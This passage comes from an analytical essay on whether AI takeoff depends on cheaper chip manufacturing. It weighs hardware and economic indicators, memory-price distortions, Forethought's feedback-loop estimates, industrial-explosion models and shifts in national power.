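Time measures include the months from first design to tape-out, from tape-out to working chips, and from breaking ground on a fab to volume production. Outsiders can often work out these times from dated announcements, but costs are harder to work out.

Defect density, output per worker and the capital needed for a given capacity measure a plant's performance. Output per worker has to be in wafers or bits of memory rather than dollars, because a price rise increases the dollar figure even when workers produce no more.

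Shipments of lithography machines, other tool orders, and wafer and packaging capacity indicate how many chips the industry will be able to make in a year or two. But tool orders can also rise because manufacturing is getting harder. Bajarin reports projections of $125 to 145 billion in tool spending for 2026, with some estimates above $170 billion, and attributes the growth less to new fabs than to each new process needing more machines.

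The last measurement is research productivity, which reflects how many researchers it takes to double a technology's level. Bloom and colleagues calculated researcher numbers from spending, so their count would not change if a company replaced its engineers with equally expensive AI. Counting people would be a better way to detect AI's contribution.

| Measure | Source | Latest value | Historical trend | What would count as a signal | Before or after hardware speeds up |
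|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per billion transistors, large AI chip | Bajarin | $5.40 at 5 nm, about $11 expected at A16 | fell 20–30% a year for decades, then flattened | a fall of a third from one process to the next, at steady margins | after |
| Computing per dollar | Epoch AI | +49% a year since 2023 | about +53% a year, 1940–2014 | over +100% a year for two years, at steady margins | at the same time |
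| Capital cost of 50,000 wafers a month | Bajarin | $28–30 billion at 2 nm | up about 1.8-fold since 5 nm | a fall at the next process, before subsidies | after |
| First design work to tape-out | SemiAnalysis | 16 months (Jalapeño) | two to three years | under six months at several companies, with working first silicon | before |
| Tape-out to first chips | SemiAnalysis | about 6 months (Jalapeño) | no public series | under three months for ordinary orders | before |
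| Building a fab and reaching high volume | TSMC | 3–5 years | little change, though some recent plans are faster | under two years in several countries | before output rises, but after designs improve |
| Peak compute per wafer, similar process | derived from Epoch AI | +15–30% a year | short record | a doubling within a year | at the start |
| Standard EUV machines | ASML | about 65 expected in 2026 | 42 in 2024, 44 in 2025 | over 200 a year by 2028 | one to two years before output rises |
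| Researchers per doubling of chip density | Bloom and colleagues | 18 times the early 1970s level | up about 7% a year | a fall lasting several years | before in principle, but visible late |

The thresholds are rough judgements, set well beyond what human engineers have managed recently. The EUV machine threshold is the Samsung engineer's test described earlier.

None of the nine measures has crossed its threshold. Design time has moved the most, but the evidence is a single chip from a very strong, well-funded team. EUV output is rising quickly because customers want more machines than ASML can make. Transistor costs and the capital cost of capacity are moving in the wrong direction for (d). On this evidence, the hardware loop has not visibly started, although several measures would take a year or more to show that it had.

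### More expensive memory from much the same factories

Most public figures on chips are prices, and prices can move very differently from costs:

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

When margins are stable, a fall in price is decent evidence of cheaper production. During the AI boom, margins have changed so much that we can't infer changes in production costs from prices.

The memory shortage of 2026 is the clearest example. Micron (2026) reported revenue of $41.5 billion for the quarter that ended in late May, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier. The cost of producing what it sold rose only from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion, so its gross margin rose from 37.7% to 84.6%.

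Suppose, for illustration, that Micron shipped 20% more memory than the year before. Its production cost per bit would have fallen by about 8%, while its average price per bit rose 3.7-fold. Memory factories would have become slightly more efficient, but someone who saw only the prices might think they had become far less so.

The company's accounts can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating efficiency gains. Production costs fell from 62% of revenue to 15% almost entirely because prices rose, not because production became four times as efficient. Higher prices would also inflate revenue per worker.

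In the next quarter, Micron's revenue reached $54.2 billion with a gross margin of 87%, and the company expects supply to become even tighter in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that the phone and PC unit had the highest operating margin of Micron's units and was the only one to ship less memory than before.

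The choice of price also matters. The market researcher TrendForce tracks contract prices for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, which also goes into the high-bandwidth stacks beside AI chips. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites TrendForce figures showing that prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, with a 20% rise forecast for the fourth. Together these rises would triple the price in nine months.

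Yet Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), another report of TrendForce's research, says that the DRAM industry's revenue grew only 24.5% in the third quarter. Unless shipments fell, the average price customers paid must have risen much less than 40%. Long-term agreements probably explain part of the gap, since Yicai reports that they cap prices for nearly half of fourth-quarter purchases.

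For AI companies, the shortage makes computing look more expensive to produce than it is. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that the big cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory and flash storage rising from 47% of that spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027. For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027, but the amount spent on everything else would fall from $105 to $95. Dividing spending by compute would show a sharp rise in cost, even if every fab had become more efficient.

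The effect on a single chip could also be large. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027 for HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte, compared with the about $15 Epoch AI assumed for the older memory in Nvidia's B200. At those prices, the B200's 192 gigabytes would cost $4,600 to $8,400 instead of $2,900. Some of the difference is because HBM4 is a better product, so a quality-adjusted index would show a smaller rise.

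### A glut would look like progress

The opposite mistake is to treat a fall in price as a fall in cost. At Micron's margin of about 85%, memory that costs $10 to make sells for $67. If the margin returned to the 38% of a year earlier, the same memory would sell for $16, a 76% drop, even though it still cost $10 to make.

In 2023, memory makers sold much of their output at a loss after demand for phones and PCs fell and left them with too much stock. They are now spending heavily on new capacity. Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported in March that Micron would spend more than $25 billion in its 2026 financial year and raise that by over $10 billion in 2027.

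If the new plants open when demand is weak, memory could become much cheaper just as AI systems become much more capable, which would look exactly like the early sign in (d). Investors may already expect the boom to end. Morningstar's *Micron Technology Inc MU* lists the company's shares at about eight times its yearly earnings, which is low for a business growing this fast.

There is no sign of a glut yet. According to EconoTimes, TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to be rising by only zero to 5% a quarter by late 2027. Even so, the forecasts imply that prices will be 8 to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

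### Telling AI apart from learning, subsidies and demand

Adjusting for margins removes most of the effect of scarcity or a glut, but production costs also fall for ordinary reasons. Several measures together can narrow down the cause, and the table shows the pattern each cause would tend to produce.

| Cause | Selling price | Production cost per chip | Time from tape-out to chip | People needed per doubling |
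|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | falls slowly | falls as total output grows | changes little | keeps rising |
| Subsidies | changes little | falls for the subsidised company | no change | keeps rising |
| Scarcity | rises | changes little | the same or longer | keeps rising |
| Glut | falls sharply | rises, because idle machines still cost money | shorter, because queues shrink | keeps rising |
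| AI improving production | may go either way | falls faster than learning predicts | shorter even in full fabs | falls |

If costs, production times and the number of people needed all fall while fabs are full, that is good evidence that AI is contributing. Any one of them could fall for other reasons. For example, a fab that loses a fifth of its orders can finish the remaining wafers much sooner, so a shorter production time is weak evidence unless the fab is busy.

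By the earlier estimate, experience alone might lower costs by up to about 13% a year, so a 15% fall would not show that the loop had started. A 40% fall on a new process, with margins unchanged, would be stronger evidence because experience could not easily explain it.

Subsidies are easier to correct for because companies report them. In the nine months to May 2026, Micron received $3.0 billion in government incentives and spent $19.6 billion on plant and equipment. An analyst who counted only the net amount would underestimate the cost of its new capacity by 15%.

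A comparison between fabs would be better evidence than any industry average. If a chipmaker introduced an AI system in one of two similar fabs and yields rose faster there, the gap would be hard to attribute to learning, subsidies or demand, because those would affect both fabs. The major chipmakers have enough fabs to run such comparisons, and may well do so internally.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

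Nordhaus looked for signs that the whole economy was approaching explosive growth. In his model, companies produce goods with labour and "information capital", meaning rapidly improving computers and software. If information capital can replace labour easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above one), its share of income grows. Capital then produces more capital with less and less need for workers, and growth accelerates.

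He simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth was unremarkable for decades, then rose past the top of his chart after about 70 years. He defined the singularity as the point where growth passes 20% a year. The simulation reached that point when capital's share of income passed about 80%.

Nordhaus then looked for six signs of this process in American data series, most of which ended in 2014 or 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since turned three of these signs into a monthly tracker with 12 indicators. The last column below is based on the July 2026 version of the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

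| Sign | What Nordhaus found | Stanford's treatment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | ambiguous, with an elasticity near one | dropped because it is hard to measure |
| Productivity growth accelerates | no; about 1% a year in 2000–14, well below the 1950s peak | no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | strong evidence |
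| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | no; the ratio had been falling slowly | dropped because the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | yes, though the share of computers themselves had fallen | mild to strong evidence, depending on the series |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | no sign of it outside the technology industries | dropped for lack of regular estimates |

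Nordhaus extended the trends for the two positive signs in a straight line. If they continued, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate. He concluded that the singularity was not near, both then and in the journal version, Nordhaus (2021).

The dates are the weakest part of Nordhaus's exercise, because a straight line is a poor way to date an accelerating process and his data end before the current AI boom. In a forum discussion titled *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant objected that the method applies an opinionated model to a small amount of fairly short-term data. Nordhaus also doesn't test for recursive self-improvement. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth in his model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

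The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's 12 indicators add measures such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The lab found no decisive evidence overall. The indicator for real interest rates had moved up from neutral in an earlier version to mild.

The lab rates each indicator by comparing it with a simulated range of values, which is based on the indicator's behaviour up to 2019 and centred on its 2010 level. A reading in the top fifth of that range counts as at least mild evidence, and one in the top twentieth counts as strong evidence. An indicator that has kept rising since 2010 can therefore be rated strong even if its trend hasn't changed recently. Both indicators rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing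 long upward trends.

Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, found no AI-driven fall in labour's share of American business income up to the first quarter of 2026. Its calculation excludes taxes on production and imports, because neither workers nor owners receive that money. Including them could make labour's share appear to fall because customs duties have surged recently.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares recent productivity gains with those after the 2009 financial crisis, when companies cut labour faster than output fell. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual rate of about 3% a year to about 5%.

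One of Stanford's indicators estimates how much of each dollar customers spend on electronics goes to capital rather than labour, across the whole supply chain. If the share reached 100%, machines would be making electronics, including the parts and materials, without any human labour, and chip production would be a fully automated loop. The share is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign of such a loop in the data.

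Even this indicator could be misleading during a shortage. Nordhaus counts all income that doesn't go to workers as income from capital, including profits like Micron's. If the electronics indicator treats profits similarly, high memory prices could raise it even if manufacturers added no robots.

All these tests would give late warning at best, because chips could improve very quickly for several product generations before the American economy grew noticeably faster.

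### Newman's early indicators

Newman proposed measures much closer to AI research. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* he suggests watching four things.

He puts the most weight on how quickly AI improves compared with the growth of research spending. If progress continues only because companies keep spending exponentially more, he counts that as evidence against a takeoff, since spending must eventually level off. He thinks this is especially true if much of the money goes into areas that AI can't easily advance, such as chip manufacturing. The current evidence is mixed, since Anthropic's progress has sped up while its compute was still growing.

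Newman would also track how advanced AI's research tasks are. When he wrote, he believed that AI did only routine coding and some work on training data. He thought that a move to work such as improving training algorithms would be necessary for a takeoff but not sufficient. The kernels that OpenAI's coding agent wrote for Jalapeño clearly show that AI's work has become more advanced since then.

His third indicator is how much leading models depend on training data written by people. He argues that self-improvement will have little effect until developers no longer need such data. Reinforcement learning has reduced this dependence because a model can learn from whether its code runs or its answer is correct, but pretraining still relies on human text.

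The last measurement is whether more capable systems cost more to run. Self-improvement works best if AI researchers are much cheaper than human ones. Better chips and software have considerably raised the output of each data centre, but the memory shortage works against this gain.

Three of Newman's four indicators can be measured without information from a factory, and the fourth depends on hardware only through the cost of running models. The list is therefore a better guide to the software loop than to (d). It would show rapid progress on existing chips, which most of the nine hardware measures would miss.

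### The figures that companies keep to themselves

The most informative numbers about chip factories are largely trade secrets. TSMC, Samsung and Intel don't regularly publish defect density, cycle time or running costs for each process. They also don't report how many rounds of experiments a new process needed, or how yields compare between factories with and without a particular AI system.

TechInsights' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Economics*, a page advertising the firm's cost models, states that suppliers hide their internal costs more as the technology gets more advanced. The firm sells reconstructions of these costs built from more than 1,200 standard sequences of manufacturing steps. Bajarin also had to piece together his transistor cost figures from many sources.

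Such models work well enough while factories operate much as they did before. But an abrupt improvement inside a fab could go unnoticed until the modellers changed their assumptions. Outsiders could therefore be slowest to notice a change in cost when it is abrupt, which is the case that matters for (d).

AI companies hold back important figures as well. OpenAI, for instance, hasn't disclosed how many engineering hours its models saved on Jalapeño. Governments could ask for these numbers in confidence, as some already do with other commercially sensitive data. Quarterly figures for cycle time and yield from three or four chipmakers would be more useful than price charts.

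### Which measures to watch

Production time deserves more weight than cost, because a fixed production delay limits how fast the hardware loop can run, whatever chips cost. A chipmaker could halve that delay while raising its prices, and someone tracking only prices would mistake this for a setback.

Time is also easier to observe from outside. When a company announces a tape-out and later shows a working chip, observers can tell roughly how long the step between them took. Companies choose where to start the count, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño, so observers should use the same two milestones each time. They should also look at several companies, because a single project may be fast only because it had priority in the queue.

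For the chip technology loop, the best early measures are design time and compute per wafer on an unchanged manufacturing process. If several companies started producing working designs in under six months, and each new design doubled the compute per wafer, AI-driven hardware improvement would be well under way, whatever chips cost to make. The number of human engineers per design would help show how much of the improvement was due to AI.

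For the chip production loop, the most important measurements are lithography shipments and the time needed to build and equip a fab. Fabs need the machines before they can make more chips, so a jump in ASML's deliveries would give perhaps one to two years' notice of a jump in chip output, though it would not show what caused the jump.

Cost is still a useful check on the other measures once an analyst has allowed for margins, subsidies and learning, but it is a poor early warning. Reading (d) is more plausible if "cheaper manufacturing" is replaced with "faster production", though even then it would warn only of growth that depends on new chips.

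## What each answer implies for the speed of takeoff

If chip factories have to improve before AI can, takeoff should be slow and fairly easy to see coming. If they don't, most of the takeoff could happen before anyone notices a change in a chip factory. Forethought has roughly estimated the probabilities of these possibilities.

### The slowest loop has the best odds

Forethought estimates how likely each loop is to keep AI progress accelerating by itself once AI does all the work in it, and how much each loop could add to effective compute before reaching physical limits. The last column gives those potential gains in doublings.

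| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement | In doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months | about 50% | about 12 orders of magnitude | 40 |
| Chip technology | many months | about 65% | about 6 orders of magnitude | 20 |
| Chip production | years | about 80% | about 5 orders of magnitude | 17 |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the odds again leave out human obstacles. The figure for software is based on estimated returns of about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could accelerate or slow down. The figure for chip technology is based on the historical returns of about five, with the reductions described earlier.

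The 80% estimate for chip production rests more on a simple argument than on data. If robots can build everything that production needs, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. That makes the returns one, and any improvement in the robots raises the returns further. Scarce raw materials could lower them, though innovation has usually more than made up for scarcity. The argument is fairly convincing, but it applies only once robots can do all the physical work, so this loop starts last even though it has the best odds.

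The combined odds say more about the original claim. Forethought gives software and chip technology together a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops together 90%. If adding a loop never weakens the others, these figures imply the following split:

- **50%:** software is enough by itself.
- **25%:** acceleration also needs AI-driven chip technology.
- **15%:** it also needs AI and robots to build chips and fabs.
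- **10%:** it doesn't happen even then.

By Forethought's estimates, an intelligence explosion has to wait for automated chip production in only about 15% of cases. The figure could rise to as much as 40% if manufacturing includes the research at TSMC and ASML, which is part of the chip technology loop. Even then, some of the gains would come from better designs, and none of this requires production to get cheaper.

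### Where the limits come from

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), another rough research note, explains the estimate of how much software could improve. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Forethought assumes that the first AI system as capable as the best humans will take about 10²⁹ to train, so better software could reduce this by at least five orders of magnitude. It adds another four to ten because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to fit the brain inside a body. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

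Landauer's limit allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule of energy. At about ten erasures per operation, a chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so their efficiency could improve by roughly six and a half orders of magnitude.

Energy limits production. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these give a 300,000-fold increase, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Raising today's energy use 3,000-fold would mean capturing roughly a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so this is a physical limit that any society is unlikely to reach. Some of the increase has already happened, as 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things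 very crazy, very fast* puts AI data centres at about 1% of electricity use.

Neither hardware limit accounts for cost, so a chip close to Landauer's limit might be far too expensive to make. For the first years of a takeoff, though, the delays matter more than the limits. In the earlier example with a fixed half-year of fabrication, the 20 doublings available to chip technology took 13 years.

### Gradual, bumpy and rapid

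Forethought describes three scenarios it considers fairly plausible. In the **gradual** scenario, improvements in software and chip technology aren't enough to keep AI progress accelerating, even together. Sustained acceleration begins only once AI and robots also build chips and fabs. Because of the delays, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, but eventually effective compute doubles every few months or faster. Manufacturing advances come before the fast phase and continue during it, as the original claim says.

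80,000 Hours describes GATE, an economic model by Epoch AI that starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. In the model, companies reinvest their earnings in more computing hardware. With the default settings, the economy doubles within five years, by which time it is growing 20% a year. After 15 years, it is 30 times its original size.

In the **bumpy** scenario, software improves rapidly but slows down after raising effective compute by about three orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this amounts to three years of progress in a short burst. Forethought estimates that this is roughly the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Further progress then depends on chips and factories, which improve slowly at first and extremely fast later. In this scenario, the first burst doesn't require advances in chip manufacturing, but the second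 fast phase does.

In the **rapid** scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in chipmaking before the software gains run out, so hardware improvements continue the progress with no noticeable slowdown. AI therefore improves rapidly before chipmaking speeds up, which is the reverse of the order in the claim.

According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that automated research would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. If the acceleration ended after that year, three years of progress would be about the size of the bumpy scenario, and ten would be well within the rapid one.

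The smooth handover from software to hardware improvement is the least convincing part of the rapid scenario. If software improvements ran out within months, the extra chips would still be a year or more away, even if AI halved the time it takes to build a fab. New chip designs made in existing fabs could fill part of the gap. The Samsung engineer's guess in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that AI would speed up chip production only slightly also suggests a delay, though it accounts only for faster work. Hardware improvement would therefore probably pause after even a very large software explosion, unless AI found a quite different way to make chips.

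### Robots that build robots

The gradual scenario and the later part of the bumpy one depend on how fast industry can grow once machines do the work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar, divides that growth into three stages.

It begins with **AI-directed human labour**. AI watches people work through cameras and microphones, tells them how to do it better and reorganises their companies. Forethought estimates that workers would become about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. Office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce, bringing the total gain to about tenfold.

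A threefold gain seems too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* notes that a factory near the top of its industry makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average one. It assumes that AI could close only a third of such gaps, for a gain of about 12%. Chipmaking would benefit even less, because TSMC already leads its field and machines already carry the wafers around its fabs.

Next come **fully autonomous robot factories**, which build more robots and more factories. Forethought estimates their initial doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they contain:

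doubling time = value of physical capital / value it produces in a year

American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value were new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Forethought expects AI management to make the capital two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

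The other method works out how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night as well as the best people would do six times as much, worth $240,000, and would earn back a cost of $100,000 in five months. But the robots also need new factories, and putting those up in weeks would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this gives one to two years. Free AI labour in engineering and management might then halve that, to about a year. (One appendix settles on "a few years" instead.)

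Robots would get cheaper with experience. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, their number would be doubling every week after about two years at the fast end of that range and about ten at the slow end. Eventually nanotechnology (very small machines) could build things even faster, because small objects take less time to make. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which suggests that doubling times this short are physically possible.

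Construction delays would make this acceleration much weaker. Part 3 describes a simple economy that reinvests everything it makes. If *r* is its growth rate without delays and *L* is the time before new equipment starts working, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*)

An economy that would double every year without delays takes about 16 months to double if the delay *L* is half a year. If its machines become ten times as productive, it would double every five weeks without delays, but with the same half-year delay it still takes almost four months.

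### Growth in a real economy

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast the economy could grow if machines replaced all workers but production methods stayed as they were in 2017. He uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that output could double roughly every year, and that doubling would take less than two years even with construction delays. These figures assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months.

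*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* identifies electricity and other utilities as the slowest essential sector to expand. Under the most plausible assumptions, their output takes four to five years to double after full automation, and the next doubling takes roughly half as long. The first doubling would take longer because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery.

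A fast takeoff does not require cheaper chips. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* tests a case where robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker takes ten times as much computing. With factories running at today's hours, the economy still doubles in just over two years, compared with about 15 months in the central case. Robots and chips are only a small part of what such an economy has to build.

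Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers at the start of the boom, which would make physical goods more expensive. Someone waiting for cheaper manufacturing as a warning would then see prices rise instead.

An economy can double without its supply of advanced chips doubling, which is the weak point for this question. In the discussion of Part 1, one reader suggested that leading-edge chips could be the main bottleneck. The author replied that chips are a small share of the capital and that building more capacity could make up for long lead times, but had not studied the sector in detail. Part 3 later included separate delays for chipmaking. It uses 90 days as the time to process an advanced wafer and assumes that AI could cut production times in most industries to a third. That would leave 30 days, which is close to the best case for existing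 methods, in which no wafer ever has to wait.

### Skipping the industrial stage

Some people expect no such gradual growth. They argue that superhuman researchers could invent a new way of making things, such as nanotechnology, mostly by thinking and running simulations. Their progress would depend on computing power rather than the size of industry, so they could go from today's fabs to something vastly better without an industrial boom in between. Forethought also says growth could be faster if AI developed advanced nanotechnology early.

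Another proposal starts with a thousand engineered organisms the size of fruit flies, weighing a gram in total. If their number doubled every two days, after 100 days they would weigh a billion tonnes, and they would then merge to form ten billion robots of 100 kilograms each. The arithmetic is right, but no known animal grows by merging millions of smaller ones, and larger animals generally reproduce more slowly. Designing such an organism would probably take an AI already far beyond human biologists.

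The main reply is that people or robots would have to build the first new machines with existing tools. Early nanotechnology would probably need very pure materials and break down often, so it would have to go through several generations before it was useful. Many experiments would depend on the results of earlier ones, and imaging instruments that work at that scale are slow and easily disturbed. One guess is that human researchers could develop the technology for about a billion dollars. If so, a rich AI company would be limited by time rather than money.

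Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it quite plausible that automated AI research would leave human experts far behind. It is less sure that a large supply of these AI experts could then build radical technologies within a couple of years, because something other than a shortage of brilliant workers may be holding those technologies back. The slow introduction of ASML's high-NA machines supports that doubt. A superhuman designer might need fewer attempts, but nobody has good evidence on how many fewer.

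Reading (b) says that AI hardware cannot improve fast until chips are cheaper to make. If the jump did happen, this could be true without being reassuring, because manufacturing would have improved before the hardware did, but all at once and within a laboratory. Outsiders would get the warning described in the original argument only if manufacturing improved slowly enough for them to see it.

### How much warning each scenario gives

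The table gives rough estimates of the warning that factories would provide, based on the delays above.

| Scenario | When manufacturing advances | Warning from factories |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | before and during the fast phase | about five years or more |
| Bumpy | between the software burst and the later fast phase | none before the burst, then perhaps three to five years |
| Rapid | after software has taken off | none before takeoff, and perhaps a year before hardware speeds up |
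| Jump to new methods | after AI research becomes superhuman | little or none |

A gradual takeoff would be easy to notice. In Part 2, the number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million in about four years when factories run around the clock. A small project would be less noticeable but also slower. In a simplified version of the model, investing 13% of national output in a self-reproducing industry doubles the economy in about five years, while investing 0.1% takes about twelve.

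In the bumpy and rapid scenarios, any early warning must come from AI research. Forethought points out that AI will take over research tasks gradually, which makes the change less sudden. METR's finding about Anthropic's faster progress may be such a warning, and that progress did not require chip factories to change first.

Forethought observes that people have done relatively little strategic thinking about the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which AI becomes far more capable than people only after long delays and industrial expansion. A government that prepared only for the rapid scenario could waste the years of delay.

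### Who would hold power

A software explosion would favour whoever already owned the most AI chips and the best algorithms. Most of these chips and algorithms are in the United States. Forethought thinks power could end up with a single country or even a single company.

If chip technology had to improve as well, the owners of chips and algorithms would still be in charge, but they would depend on other countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. These countries could demand a share of the benefits or a say in how AI developers used the chips. Their influence would last only until someone could replace what they supply, and a sufficiently capable AI might help its owner do that.

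If robots had to build many more factories, takeoff would be slower and power would spread further, to countries with mines, energy and construction industries. These countries would not necessarily be more democratic. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to do better in this case because they can expand industry quickly and have fewer regulations. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the industrial one.

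Takeoff could also leave one country dominant. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* asks whether the leader in AI could gain decisive power through economic growth alone. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that the United States could grow to produce more than half of world output. China might do so instead if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

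The outcome would depend heavily on who started first. Binder notes that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But if software gains stalled early, as in the bumpy scenario, other countries might get AI of similar quality before most of the factories were built, and they would have several years to catch up.

Within each country, ordinary people could lose influence. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. Robot factories could supply both the revenue and the weapons. He compares a state with these factories to one that is funded by oil and can ignore its people.
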